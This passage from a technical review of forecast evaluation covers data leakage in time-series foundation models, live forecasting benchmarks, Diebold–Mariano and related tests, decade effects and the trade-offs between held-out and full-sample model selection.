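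When the models had trained on US firms, adding training data from after the forecast date usually made the US forecasts worse. The version trained only on data up to the forecast date had a lower squared error than the average of the three later versions in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Adding the last permissible year of training data reduced the error by 0.72 points on average, where a point is 1% of the squared error from forecasting the past average return. Adding the next year, which went past the forecast date, increased it by 5.65 points.

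The results were more mixed with other training data. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in the same points, from using the later versions. A positive figure means later training helped.

| Training data | US market | Combinations improved | 13 other markets | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
| Firms worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
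| Firms worldwide and factor returns | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

Chen and colleagues explain the losses with an identity. If e is the error of the permissible forecast and D is the amount by which the later version changes that forecast, the improvement in squared error is

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

Suppose the permissible forecast is 2 points too low. Raising it by 1 reduces the squared error by 3, while lowering it by 1 adds 5. If both changes are equally likely, the squared error rises by 1 on average, which is D². A later version therefore has to move forecasts towards the truth fairly reliably to break even. In the US tests, the correlation between changes and errors needed to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014.

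This explains why the changes did harm, but not why training on the outcomes didn't steer them in the right direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships from later periods may suit earlier markets less well, but that doesn't easily explain why one extra year should do so much harm. The lack of benefit is less surprising. The models trained on daily returns of individual firms and then forecast monthly returns of whole markets, so they had little opportunity to reproduce memorized outcomes.

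Leakage could therefore raise or lower the gain measured in a frozen-choice test. If only the benchmark benefited from training on the held-out years, the chosen structure would look worse than it is. The safest remedy is to use a model whose training data end before the first held-out forecast. If no such version exists, the analyst can test on data from after the model's release, but shouldn't attribute any drop in accuracy to leakage, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after Chronos's release was easier to forecast than earlier rainfall, and that this gap was about twice as large as the difference they were trying to measure.

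### Forecasting data that do not exist yet

Registering forecasts before the outcomes exist prevents most of these problems. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this for electricity data. In each round, participants receive the latest 1,000 observations of every series and submit forecasts before the next observation arrives. For one set of German electricity-load series, they have from 8:00 to 8:14 UTC to forecast the next day at 15-minute intervals. The platform rejects late submissions and scores the rest when the data come in. It also archives every version of the data, so researchers can check what was available at the time.

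Testing a model on data from after its release gives weaker protection than forecasting outcomes that are still unknown. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a preregistered comparison of forecasts for the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, uses both kinds of test. In the first, the outcomes came after the models' public release but were already known when the researchers ran the forecasts, so the researchers could have seen them even though the models can't have trained on them. In the second, a scheduled program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after the forecast period begins, while most of the outcomes are still unknown.

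Live tests need rules for models that enter late, because a model first scored in a calm month could look better than one that was also scored during a crisis. TS-Arena compares two models only on rounds that both entered. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another live benchmark, never scores a new model on outcomes that were observable before it was entered. But neither rule removes selection bias if someone enters ten models and reports only the best.

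The main drawback of live testing is the delay. Every score in a live benchmark has to wait for the outcome (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026). With 15-minute electricity data, a platform can collect thousands of outcomes in a month, but an analyst who freezes a partition of quarterly series at the end of 2026 has to wait until the end of 2036 for ten yearly test windows. In the meantime, the analyst can report the test on past data and add registered forecasts each quarter.

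## How sure can one be of a gain measured over ten yearly windows?

Roshka's frozen partition almost certainly beat the benchmark in 2015–2024 by more than year-to-year noise can explain. The average gain was 0.050, and the yearly gains varied so little that every standard test gives a clear result. It is much less certain that the partition will beat the benchmark in the next decade, because all ten windows come from one decade and contain almost no information about how much gains differ between decades.

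### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test for comparing two sets of forecasts in 1995. It uses the loss differential, d, which is the benchmark's loss minus the chosen structure's loss in the same window. The loss can be squared error or any other measure of how bad a forecast was. The null hypothesis is that d is zero on average. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for such tests, give the statistic as

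DM = √P · d̄ / σ̂

Here P is the number of windows, d̄ is the average of d, and σ̂ is an estimate of its standard deviation that can allow for dependence between windows. If the null hypothesis is true and P is large, DM falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

A yearly gain in R² is already a loss differential, with the squared errors divided by the year's total variation.

With only ten windows, σ̂ is itself uncertain, and the 1.96 threshold is too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two corrections in 1997. They multiply DM by

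√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

where h is the forecast horizon, and they take the threshold from the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten windows and h = 1, the factor is √0.9, or 0.949, and the threshold is 2.26. When h = 1, these corrections turn DM into the ordinary t-test for an average, because the factor has the same effect as dividing the squared deviations by P − 1 instead of P.

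The three yearly gains in the opening example (+0.10, +0.10 and −0.10) average 0.033 with a standard deviation of 0.115, so t is only 0.5. For the frozen partition, Roshka reports t = 9.11. This implies that the yearly gains have a standard deviation of 0.050 × √10 / 9.11 = 0.017 and that their average, 0.050, has a standard error of 0.0055. The 95% interval for the average, from the t distribution, is +0.038 to +0.062.

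Roshka's own interval, +0.040 to +0.061, comes from a bootstrap, which draws ten results at random from the ten yearly gains, allowing repeats, and averages them. The interval covers the middle 95% of the averages from 10,000 such draws. With so few years, such an interval tends to be slightly too narrow. It also could not have included zero, because all ten gains were positive and so every draw has a positive average.

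A sign test counts wins without regard to the size of the gains. If the two models were equally good and the years independent, the partition would win all ten with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The count adds little to the t-test here, because ten wins out of ten would happen about 98% of the time if the true gain were 0.050 and the yearly gains were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.017. The sign test's advantage is that one freak year cannot produce the result.

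The result doesn't depend on the choice of squared error either. In the exploratory comparison, the partition lowered the average absolute error from 0.129 to 0.120, again with an improvement in every year.

### When good years come in runs

If good years tend to follow good years, ten windows contain less information than ten independent ones. Some dependence is likely in Roshka's design, because the training windows for neighbouring test years share four of their five years.

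For the exploratory partition, Roshka measured a correlation of 0.11 between one year's gain and the next. A standard approximation converts this into an effective number of independent windows:

10 × (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 8

The sign-test probability then rises to 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%. The conversion is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not a count of wins.

A larger problem is that ten years are too few to measure the correlation reliably. Its standard error is about 0.3, and estimates from short series tend to be too low. If the true correlation were 0.5, the ten years would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The sign-test probability would be about 10%, and the t-statistic would fall from 9.11 to roughly 5.3, still above the threshold of 4.30 for three independent windows.

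The Diebold–Mariano statistic can take dependence into account through σ̂:

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the yearly gains, γ₁ is the covariance between gains one year apart, and so on. The weights w shrink as the gap between years grows. With one lag and a weight of ½, the variance rises by 11%, so the exploratory partition's t falls from 7.76 to 7.76/√1.11 = 7.37. Roshka reports values between 6.84 and 7.38 with one to three lags. A bootstrap that draws runs of two or three consecutive years gives intervals from +0.035 or +0.036 to +0.059, almost the same as without the correction.

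Estimating extra covariances from a short record adds error that the usual 1.96 threshold does not account for. Shin and Schor simulated forecasts of equal accuracy and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference. The table gives results for 75 forecasts, tested at the 5% level.

| Test | False findings, one step ahead | Twelve steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% |
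| With the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold corrections | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Many lags, usual threshold | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Many lags, adjusted threshold | 4.4% | 5.2% |

The last two rows use the same statistic and differ only in the threshold. The adjusted threshold depends on b, the number of lags (plus one) as a share of the number of windows:

threshold = 1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

For ten windows and three lags, b is 0.4 and the threshold is 3.18. Roshka's lowest statistic, 6.84, is more than twice that. But the formula is an approximation for longer records, and Roshka uses the corrected statistics only as a sanity check.

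The correction matters more in closer cases. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a "no change" forecast over the 40 quarters of 2007–2016. The original statistic was 2.79, apparently clear evidence that the professional forecasts were better. The difference was not significant in any of the four tests designed for short samples. One of them, by Ibragimov and Müller, splits the record into blocks and runs a t-test on the block averages. With five blocks, t was 2.15, below the threshold of 2.78.

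Scoring by calendar year works much like a block test, since it groups 40 quarters into ten blocks. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, recommend the block test for rolling-window forecasts. In one of their simulations, with skewed data and 100 forecasts, a Diebold–Mariano test with a standard correction for dependence gave false findings 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the block test using two blocks of 50. Blocks of four quarters are much shorter, so dependence can carry over from one to the next.

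### True coefficients or estimated ones

A test of equal accuracy can concern either how well two models would forecast with their true coefficients or how well they forecast with estimated ones. Kenneth West developed the theory for true coefficients in 1996. Its null hypothesis is that the two models would forecast equally well if their coefficients were set to their population values, which are the values that unlimited data would give.

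In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) argued that this is the wrong hypothesis for someone choosing how to forecast. They evaluate the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the training window. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are estimated imprecisely.

The better structure can differ between the two hypotheses. Suppose that in the 36-series example, the technology firms have a true persistence of 0.62 and the common persistence is 0.60. With true coefficients, giving these firms their own model is better, because the common value adds an error of 0.02² = 0.0004 (as a multiple of the series' variance). But the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients from only five years of data. A separate estimate from 240 observations has a sampling variance of about 0.0026, and the common estimate from 720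 observations has one of about 0.0009. Estimation therefore adds an error of 0.0026 to the local model, while the global model's total added error is 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0013, so the global model forecasts better even though its assumption of a common persistence is false.

In this example, a partition with true coefficients can never do worse than the global model, because it can give every block the same persistence. When the coefficients are estimated, splitting helps only if its benefit exceeds the loss from extra estimation error. A test that freezes the structure and re-estimates the coefficients measures this net effect, so it belongs to Giacomini and White's framework.

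The framework works best when the training window has a fixed length, so that estimation error never vanishes. Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, use it for this case and note that expanding windows would need further corrections. Roshka's window is a mild compromise between the two, since it starts each test year with 20 quarters, grows as the year's results come in, and returns to 20 at the start of the next year.

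#### Nested models

A model is nested in a larger one if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero, or equal to each other, gives the smaller model. The global model of the 36 series is nested in every partition. This is a problem for West's approach because, if the extra coefficients are useless, the two models make identical forecasts at their true coefficients, so the loss differential and its variance are always zero. The Diebold–Mariano statistic then has no well-defined limit, as Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023) explain in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*.

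When the coefficients are estimated, the larger model does worse on average because its useless coefficients add noise. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) subtracts an estimate of this noise from the larger model's squared error. The estimate is the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts.

Suppose the outcome is 2 in two successive periods. The small model forecasts 0 both times, while noise in the larger model moves its forecast to 1 in one period and −1 in the other. The small model's average squared error is 4 and the larger model's is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the raw difference is 4 − 5 = −1. The two forecasts differ by 1 each time, so the adjustment subtracts 1² = 1 from the larger model's error. The adjusted difference is 4 − (5 − 1) = 0, which correctly indicates that the extra coefficient is useless but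 the larger model isn't wrong.

Without the adjustment, the test rejects West's hypothesis far too rarely. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations with useless extra coefficients, testing at the 10% level. The unadjusted test typically rejected the hypothesis less than 1% of the time, and the adjusted test about 8% of the time.

The adjustment would be a mistake when measuring a frozen partition's practical value, because a forecaster who used the larger model in the example would actually have had a squared error of 5 instead of 4. For the technology firms, a Clark–West test could correctly detect that their persistence differs from the common value even while the separate model still made worse forecasts.

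Roshka does not use the adjustment for the main comparison, on the grounds that neither model contains the other, since the partition replaces the benchmark's second stage instead of adding to it.

#### Average accuracy and accuracy at each date

Giacomini and White also proposed a stronger null hypothesis, that nothing known at the forecast origin helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate. Zhu and Timmermann showed that this can almost never be true. With squared errors, it requires the expected outcome to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts at every date. If one model forecasts 4 and the other 6, the expected outcome has to be 5, and if a fluke in the training data moves the second forecast to 7, the expected outcome has to move to 5.5. A forecaster's estimation errors do not move the economy in this way. An analyst can sensibly test instead whether the two methods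 are equally accurate on average, which is the hypothesis behind Roshka's t of 9.11.

### The smallest gain that ten years can detect

With a yearly standard deviation of 0.017, the average gain over ten years has a standard error of 0.0055 and must reach 2.26 × 0.0055 = 0.012 to be significant at the 5% level. A structure whose true gain is 0.012 will pass this test about half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, a structure needs a true gain of about 0.017.

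| True gain in R² | Chance that ten years detect it | Years needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13% | 97 |
| 0.010 | 37% | 26 |
| 0.017 | 80% | 10 |

Ten years are therefore enough to detect a gain as large as Roshka's, but not one a fifth of that size. Finding no significant gain in a ten-year test is weak evidence that the structure is useless.

The table applies only to comparisons with this much yearly variation. A change that affects few forecasts usually produces a smaller gain, but that gain also varies less from year to year. Roshka's macroeconomic block, for instance, added only 0.002 to the panel's R² but raised it in nine years out of ten.

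An average can also hide changes in the gain during the decade. If a structure gains 0.03 a year for five years and then loses 0.03 a year for five, its average gain is zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) points out that the Diebold–Mariano test may have no power in such a case. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test instead computes the statistic over a moving part of the record and uses the largest value. With ten yearly windows, though, a part covering three-tenths of the record contains only three gains.

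### Ten years from one decade

The standard error of 0.0055 describes how much the average would vary if ten more years were drawn from the same conditions, but conditions may be different in the next ten years. Giacomini and White list reasons to expect this in economic data: laws, technologies and markets change, and so do the definitions and procedures of statistical agencies.

A two-level model separates the two kinds of variation:

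gain in a given year = μ + D + e

Here μ is the structure's average gain over many decades. D is a decade effect, which is the same for all ten years of a decade and differs between decades with standard deviation σ_D. The year effect, e, differs from year to year with standard deviation σ_Y. Ten years from one decade have an average gain of μ + D plus the average of ten year effects. Its variance around μ is

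σ_D² + σ_Y²/10

The tests above estimate only the second term. Their corrections for dependence do not help, because these corrections measure how the yearly gains vary around their average, and D is part of that average. Splitting the decade into 40 quarters would give more windows but still only one value of D.

The next table shows how much this could matter if σ_Y is 0.017. The second column is for a structure whose long-run gain is exactly zero. The other columns are for a structure that has just gained 0.050 over ten years, if nothing else is known about μ.

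| σ_D | Chance of ten wins in ten when μ = 0 | 95% range for the next decade's gain | Chance that the next decade's gain is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | +0.035 to +0.065 | below 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | +0.018 to +0.082 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 12% | −0.007 to +0.107 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 26% | −0.062 to +0.162 | 19% |

In the last row, a structure with no long-run value wins every year in about a quarter of decades and loses every year in another quarter. Under the sign test, the chance of ten wins would be 1 in 1,024. That figure is correct if the ten years are independent, but a single favourable decade effect can produce all ten wins.

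If one could add more years from the same decade, the t-test would become more misleading. The average would settle at μ + D, its standard error would shrink towards zero, and t would grow without limit even if μ were zero. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, proved that something similar can happen to the standard test by giving a counterexample in which the statistic diverges although the null hypothesis is true.

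One cannot estimate σ_D, the key unknown, from a single decade. The frozen partition's gain was 0.014 lower in 2015–2024 than in Roshka's selection period, 2010–2014. Yearly noise alone would give such differences a standard deviation of 0.0095, so there is no clear sign of a period effect. But even if period effects had a standard deviation of 0.04, the gains in two periods would differ by 0.014 or less about one time in five.

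Roshka also divided the test years of the combined American and European panel into three periods. The gain was 0.030 in 2017–2019, 0.031 in 2020–2021 and 0.030 in 2022–2024, which is good evidence that the pandemic did not disrupt the gain on that panel. However, any effect common to all eight years would be present in all three figures, so their agreement cannot rule out such an effect. Using more series from the same years would not rule it out either.

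Measuring σ_D requires several separate periods. Clark and McCracken describe a common practice of testing two periods separately, such as 1977–1989 and 1990–2003, and looking for changes in accuracy. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasts of US output growth with a "no change" forecast over three decades. The table gives the uncorrected Diebold–Mariano statistics, where positive values favour the professionals.

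| Forecast for | 1987–1996 | 1997–2006 | 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 3.61 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Two quarters ahead | 2.51 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| Four quarters ahead | 3.35 | 1.84 | 1.12 |

The professionals did better in every decade, but someone who saw only the first decade would have been much more confident about the longer forecasts than the later results warranted. The fall in the statistic from 3.35 to 1.12 still isn't firm evidence that the decades differed. Each statistic has a standard deviation of roughly 1, so the fall is only about 1.6 standard deviations of the difference. The statistics also depend on both the size and the steadiness of the advantage, and the 2008 crisis made errors in the last decade unusually erratic.

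## Is it better to hold out a later period or to use all the data and correct for the choice?

The better choice depends mainly on whether the analyst can list every structure that could have been chosen. If the list is short and complete, a corrected test on all the data is more likely to detect a real gain than a test on a later period alone. If the list is incomplete, as it usually is for a panel that researchers have studied for years, the correction is too weak and only a later period gives a fair test.

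The opening example uses the first five years of its 36 quarterly series to fit coefficients, which leaves 15 yearly windows, from 2010 to 2024. One option is to pick a partition on the first five windows, freeze it, and test it on the last ten. The other is to pick and test the partition on all 15 windows, but make the test stricter to allow for the choice.

### Choosing on the first block and testing on the second

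Luck in the selection period can carry over into the held-out period because real years are not independent. If they were, the analyst could test the chosen partition as if it had been named in advance. Suppose partition A won partly because luck added 0.02 to its gain in 2014, and half of each year's luck carries over to the next. The expected carryover is then 0.01 in 2015, 0.005 in 2016 and so on, about 0.02 in total. This adds 0.002 to A's average gain over ten test years.

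Lunde (2019), in *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series*, shows that such spillovers stop mattering as the record grows, if dependence fades as dates get further apart and the estimate is reasonably well behaved. The analyst chooses a model on the first half of the record and computes confidence intervals on the second. The series need not be stationary, so their statistical properties may change over time.

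Holding out the second half of the record guarantees valid intervals but not a good choice of model. Lunde points out that a model chosen on the first half may suit the second half badly, and that the interval can still be valid. The guarantee also covers only how the model did in the second half, not how it will do afterwards.

Grouping series makes the problem particularly severe. Suppose 30 series have the same true average, and an algorithm separates the 15 with the highest measured averages from the 15 with the lowest. The two groups' averages will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in one measured average. A t-test that ignores how the groups were formed uses a standard error of √(2/15), or about 0.37, in the same units, so t is above 4 although there is no real difference.

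Patton and Weller (2019), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering*, avoid this by forming the groups on one sample and testing them on another. They use k-means, an algorithm that sorts series into a given number of groups so that each series lies close to its group's average. In their simulations, all series had the same true average, so a test at the 5% level should have found separate groups 5% of the time. It did so between 3% and 8% of the time with a split, compared with 100% without one in every configuration but one, where it was 99%.

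An example of the method uses 24 car manufacturers. K-means divided them into two groups based on six attributes of their 1970–1975 car models, and the groups were exactly the American and the non-American firms. The table shows the gap between the groups in 1970–1975 and in the test period, measured in standard deviations across manufacturers.

| Attribute | Gap, 1970–1975 | Gap, 1976–1982 | Share remaining |
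|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.77 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Cylinders | 1.75 | 1.06 | 61% |
| Engine displacement | 1.77 | 1.28 | 72% |
| Horsepower | 1.39 | 0.77 | 55% |
| Miles per gallon | 1.61 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Weight | 1.59 | 1.03 | 65% |

The groups still differed clearly in the later period (p < 0.001), but every gap had shrunk. Patton and Weller take the shrinkage as a sign that the clustering had fitted noise as well as real differences. Some of the shrinkage may have been real, since American firms began building smaller cars after the 1973 oil crisis. Holding out the later period gives a fair measure of the later gaps but can't separate these two reasons for the shrinkage.

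Gaps between groups don't always shrink in later data. In a second example, they grouped 1,743 US mutual funds by their 1999 exposure to four sources of stock returns and tested the groups on 2000 data. The spread between the highest and lowest groups narrowed for three of the exposures but widened from 1.05 to 1.36 for the fourth, exposure to cheap "value" shares.

### Testing the best candidate on the whole record

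The econometrician Halbert White proposed the best-known correction in 2000, under the name Reality Check. Its null hypothesis is that no candidate has a true gain above zero. For the 15 yearly windows, it works like this:

1. Put the yearly gains of all candidates in a table with one row per year, and note the highest average gain.
2. Draw 15 rows at random, allowing repeats. For each candidate, take the average over the drawn rows and subtract its original average. Note the highest result.
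3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the highest result is at least as large as the gain noted in step 1.

Subtracting the original average removes each candidate's advantage but keeps realistic noise, so the draws show how well the best of several worthless candidates tends to do. Drawing whole rows preserves the similarity between candidates, and the correction is milder when they are similar. The analyst draws stretches of consecutive rows to allow for runs of good years. With only 15 rows, the result is approximate.

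If yearly noise is 0.02, the average over 15 years has a standard error of 0.0052. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single candidate named in advance needs an average gain of 0.0085 to be significant, while the best of ten independent candidates needs 0.0133.

Peter Hansen refined the test in 2005 because very poor candidates can weaken it. Suppose the analyst adds an eleventh partition that loses 0.10 a year on average, with yearly noise of 0.10. It has no chance of winning, but step 2 subtracts its average and leaves only its large noise, so the gain needed for significance rises from 0.013 to 0.042. Hansen divides each candidate's gain by its standard error, so noisy candidates no longer dominate. He also drops the assumption that clearly bad candidates have a true gain of zero. With 15 windows, a candidate is clearly bad if its average gain is more than 1.4 standard errors below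 zero.

### What splitting costs

Suppose one of ten candidate partitions has a true gain, the other nine have none, and the noise is normal and independent. If the choice is fixed after the first five years, the good partition must score best in those years and then pass an ordinary one-sided test on the later ten years. If the whole record is used, it must score best over all 15 years and pass a stricter test that corrects for choosing the best of ten partitions.

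| True gain | Wins on 5 years | Passes on the next 10 | Both | Wins and passes on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 38% | 47% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.015 | 57% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| 0.020 | 74% | 94% | 69% | 90% |

The frozen choice does worse in every row. Most of the loss comes from choosing the partition with only five years of data, which often leads to the wrong one.

But the whole-record test needs an accurate count of candidates. Suppose no partition has any value, and the analyst corrects for ten candidates but tried 44, the total for Roshka's blocks and earlier model variants. The false-positive rate is then 1 − 0.95^4.4, or 20%, instead of 5%. With 1,000 uncounted candidates, it is 99%. These figures assume independent candidates, so they are upper estimates for variants that resemble each other. The held-out test's false-positive rate stays at 5% in both cases.

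### Conditioning on the choice

Selective inference corrects for the choice in another way. It compares the winner's result only with results that would have led to the same choice. Suppose A and B are the only two partitions, their measured gains are a and b, and each has independent noise s. If A wins, its gain must exceed b. The p-value for the hypothesis that A has no true gain is therefore

p = [1 − Φ(a/s)] / [1 − Φ(b/s)]

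where Φ is again the normal probability of a lower draw. With s = 0.005 and a = 0.0125, a test that ignores the choice gives p = 0.006. If B gained 0.002, the corrected value is 0.0062/0.3446 = 0.018. If B gained 0.011, it is 0.0062/0.0139 = 0.45. In that case any win by A required a gain above 0.011, so 0.0125 is unremarkable.

The Reality Check would give about 0.012 in both cases, because it tests whether either partition has a gain. Selective inference tests whether A in particular has one, and a narrow win is weak evidence about which of two similar candidates has the gain.

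In November 2026 Akgün and colleagues applied this idea to groups of series. For each series, they compute how much more accurate one forecast is than another, then use k-means to group the series by that difference. To test whether two groups really differ, they shift the group averages closer together or further apart and find the distances at which k-means would still return the same groups. They calculate the p-value by comparing the observed distance with only those distances. The method allows for dependence between dates and between series.

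Their simulations used 80 series in three true groups. When the two forecasts were equally accurate for every series, a naive test that treated the estimated groups as known had false-positive rates of 82% to 100%. The rates were 4.0% to 7.4% for a split test, which formed the groups on the first 20% of dates, and 4.1% to 6.4% for their main selective test.

The next table shows how often each test detected real differences between the two forecasts when those differences cancelled out across the panel, leaving the forecasts equally accurate overall. The last column uses an improved estimate of how the series move together.

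| Dates | Size of differences | Split test | Selective test | Selective test, improved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Large | 68% | 11% | 35% |
| 200 | Moderate | 89% | 18% | 38% |
| 200 | Large | 100% | 48% | 92% |

Splitting was more powerful here, unlike in the example with ten partitions. Akgün and colleagues explain that the selective test discards information about how far apart the chosen groups are. A partly correct grouping also helps the split test, whereas picking the wrong candidate in the ten-partition example does not help at all. Conditioning on the choice can therefore reduce power more than holding out data does, even though it uses every date.

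#### When the advantage changes sides

The results reversed in a simulation where relative accuracy changed halfway through the record. The forecast that was better for a group in the first half was worse for it by the same amount in the second, so the average difference was zero. With 200 dates, a test that split the record in half gave a false positive in up to 94.9% of runs. The main selective test gave one in 2.9% to 7.6% of runs across all record lengths. Akgün and colleagues conclude that only the selective tests remain valid after such a break.

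That conclusion depends on the question. The selective test compares average accuracy over the whole record, where there was no real difference, while the split test compares accuracy in the later half, where there was one. The split test's 94.9% is therefore a false-positive rate only if the question is about the whole-record average.

A split after the first 20% of dates gave rates of only 5.5% to 7.8% in the same simulation, probably because its test period included dates from both before and after the break. With 200 dates, the test period contained 54 from before the break and 100 from after it, so most of the later difference cancelled out.

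The two tests can also give different results for the partitions. Suppose a partition gains 0.045 a year from 2010 to 2014 and nothing afterwards. Its average gain over the 15 years is 0.015, which the whole-record test detects 62% of the time. A forecaster who freezes the choice before testing it on 2015–2024 almost always selects the partition, but finds a significant gain in the test only 5% of the time. Both tests work correctly, but a forecaster who wants to know whether the advantage lasted needs the held-out result.

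#### Eighty-six currencies

An average can also hide differences between series, which matter when deciding whether to pool them. Akgün and colleagues forecast monthly dollar exchange rates for 86 currencies, comparing 13 methods with a benchmark model fitted to each currency separately. With the naive test, they found group differences for all 13 methods. With the selective test, they mostly found them only where a method was better or worse overall.

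One method pooled the currencies to estimate a common persistence. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the benchmark's (p = 0.69), but it was more accurate for 79 currencies and less accurate for seven, most of them tightly managed, such as Nicaragua's. One of the selective tests found this pattern significant (p = 0.02), though only when the analysis used three groups. If the pattern is real, it makes sense to use a shared model for the 79 currencies and exclude the other seven from it.

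### Where to split

An analyst who holds out data still has to decide how much. In September 2026 Li proved a limit for every design in which training comes before testing. Let T be the number of dates in the record, α the smallest share of those dates that any training run uses, β the share that the tests cover, and p the earliest test date.

- All tests fall on or after p, so βT ≤ T − p + 1.
- The model tested at p can train only on the dates before it, so αT ≤ p − 1.

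Adding the two inequalities gives αT + βT ≤ T, or

α + β ≤ 1

Freezing the partition at the end of 2014 leaves 40 of the 80 quarters to inform the choice and 40 to test it, so each share is one half. Freezing the rule for choosing the partition instead, and reapplying it each year to all earlier data, uses the record better. The choice for 2015 still uses 50% of the record, but the choice for 2024 uses 95%, and the average over the ten years is 72.5%.

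The table shows the effect of moving the freeze date for ten candidates, one of which has a true gain of 0.015.

| Years used to choose | Years used to test | Picks the right partition | Test then detects the gain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 44% | 83% | 37% |
| 5 | 10 | 57% | 77% | 44% |
| 7 | 8 | 67% | 68% | 46% |
| 10 | 5 | 78% | 51% | 40% |
| 12 | 3 | 83% | 36% | 30% |

Using anywhere from five to ten years of data for selection gives a similar result, so the exact split date matters little if the analyst fixes it in advance. For clusters, the best split may come earlier. With 200 dates and moderate differences, the split test of Akgün and colleagues succeeded in 72% of runs when it formed the clusters on 10% of the dates, in 89% when it used 20%, and in 94% when it used 30%.

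Holding out a later period has two other drawbacks. A short selection period tends to favour simple models, because complex ones need more data to show their advantage. A short test period may also miss important conditions. Li gives a worst case for this second problem. Suppose an analyst tests only five of the 15 years but wants the average gain over all 15. Two possible histories could have the same gains in the tested years but differ by 0.03 a year in the other ten. Their 15-year averages would then differ by 0.02, so an estimate based only on the tested years must be wrong by at least 0.01 for one of them. Testing ten years would halve this minimum error.

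#### Borrowing data from after the test

An analyst can get around the limit only by training on data from after the test dates. Five-fold cross-validation does this, with an α of 0.8 and a β of 1. The harm from using future data depends on how close they are to the test dates.

Li demonstrated this with 3,000 randomly generated returns, which nobody can forecast. A model forecast the sum of the next 20 returns by finding the training date with the most similar smoothed averages of past returns and copying its outcome. When Li assigned dates to the five folds at random, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32. When each fold contained consecutive dates, the correlation was 0.004, although the model still trained on 80% of the data.

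The false skill came from leakage between adjacent dates, because two 20-period sums that start one period apart share 19 of their 20 returns. With consecutive folds, only the test dates near the edges of a fold have overlapping neighbours in the training set. In a related experiment, Li excluded the training dates nearest to each test date. Leaving out two on each side cut the correlation from 0.34 to 0.13, and leaving out ten cut it to 0.01.

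A test on the final 20% of the record gave a correlation of 0.044, with a standard error of 0.028. The standard error for the consecutive folds was only 0.012 because they had five times as many test dates.

This suggests a way to improve a frozen choice without using the held-out decade, and it fits Li's advice to cross-validate during selection and then confirm the choice on later data. At the end of 2014, the analyst can score the partitions on 2005–2009 as well as 2010–2014. The coefficients for the 2005–2009 scores are fitted to later years of the selection period, with a gap between the fitting and scoring years. The choice then rests on ten yearly windows instead of five. With a true gain of 0.015, the chance of picking the right partition and confirming it rises from 44% to 60%. (A whole-record test using the same method would reach 78%.) The method relies on the early and late years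 of the selection period being alike. If the economy changed between them, the extra scores may favour a partition that no longer has an advantage.

### The case against holding out

Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian questioned the common view that a result on held-out data is more trustworthy than one on the full sample. They showed that both kinds of test have the right false-positive rate if the analyst uses the right threshold, and that both give too many false positives if the analyst searches through many models without correcting for the search. The held-out test usually has less power because it uses less data. A variable that predicts well in the full sample but not in the held-out period may therefore be a real predictor that the held-out test missed, rather than a result of overfitting.

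In a 2006 article, they extended the criticism to choosing models. Under standard conditions, picking the model with the lowest simulated forecast error can lead to too many variables, however long the record is. Criteria that use the full sample and penalise each extra coefficient eventually select the best model as the record grows.

Francis Diebold made a similar argument in 2015, twenty years after the Diebold–Mariano test appeared. He wrote that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, such as those of two institutions, but that researchers had mostly used it to compare models. He argued that full-sample methods are usually more efficient for comparing models, and that splitting the sample doesn't guarantee protection against data mining because an analyst can reuse the held-out data. He still considered split-sample tests useful for learning how models performed in particular historical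 episodes.

These objections are strongest when relationships are stable and the search is known, as in the example with ten partitions. They are weaker when the analyst can't reconstruct the search, because a full-sample penalty accounts for the coefficients in a model but not for the groupings that someone tried and abandoned.

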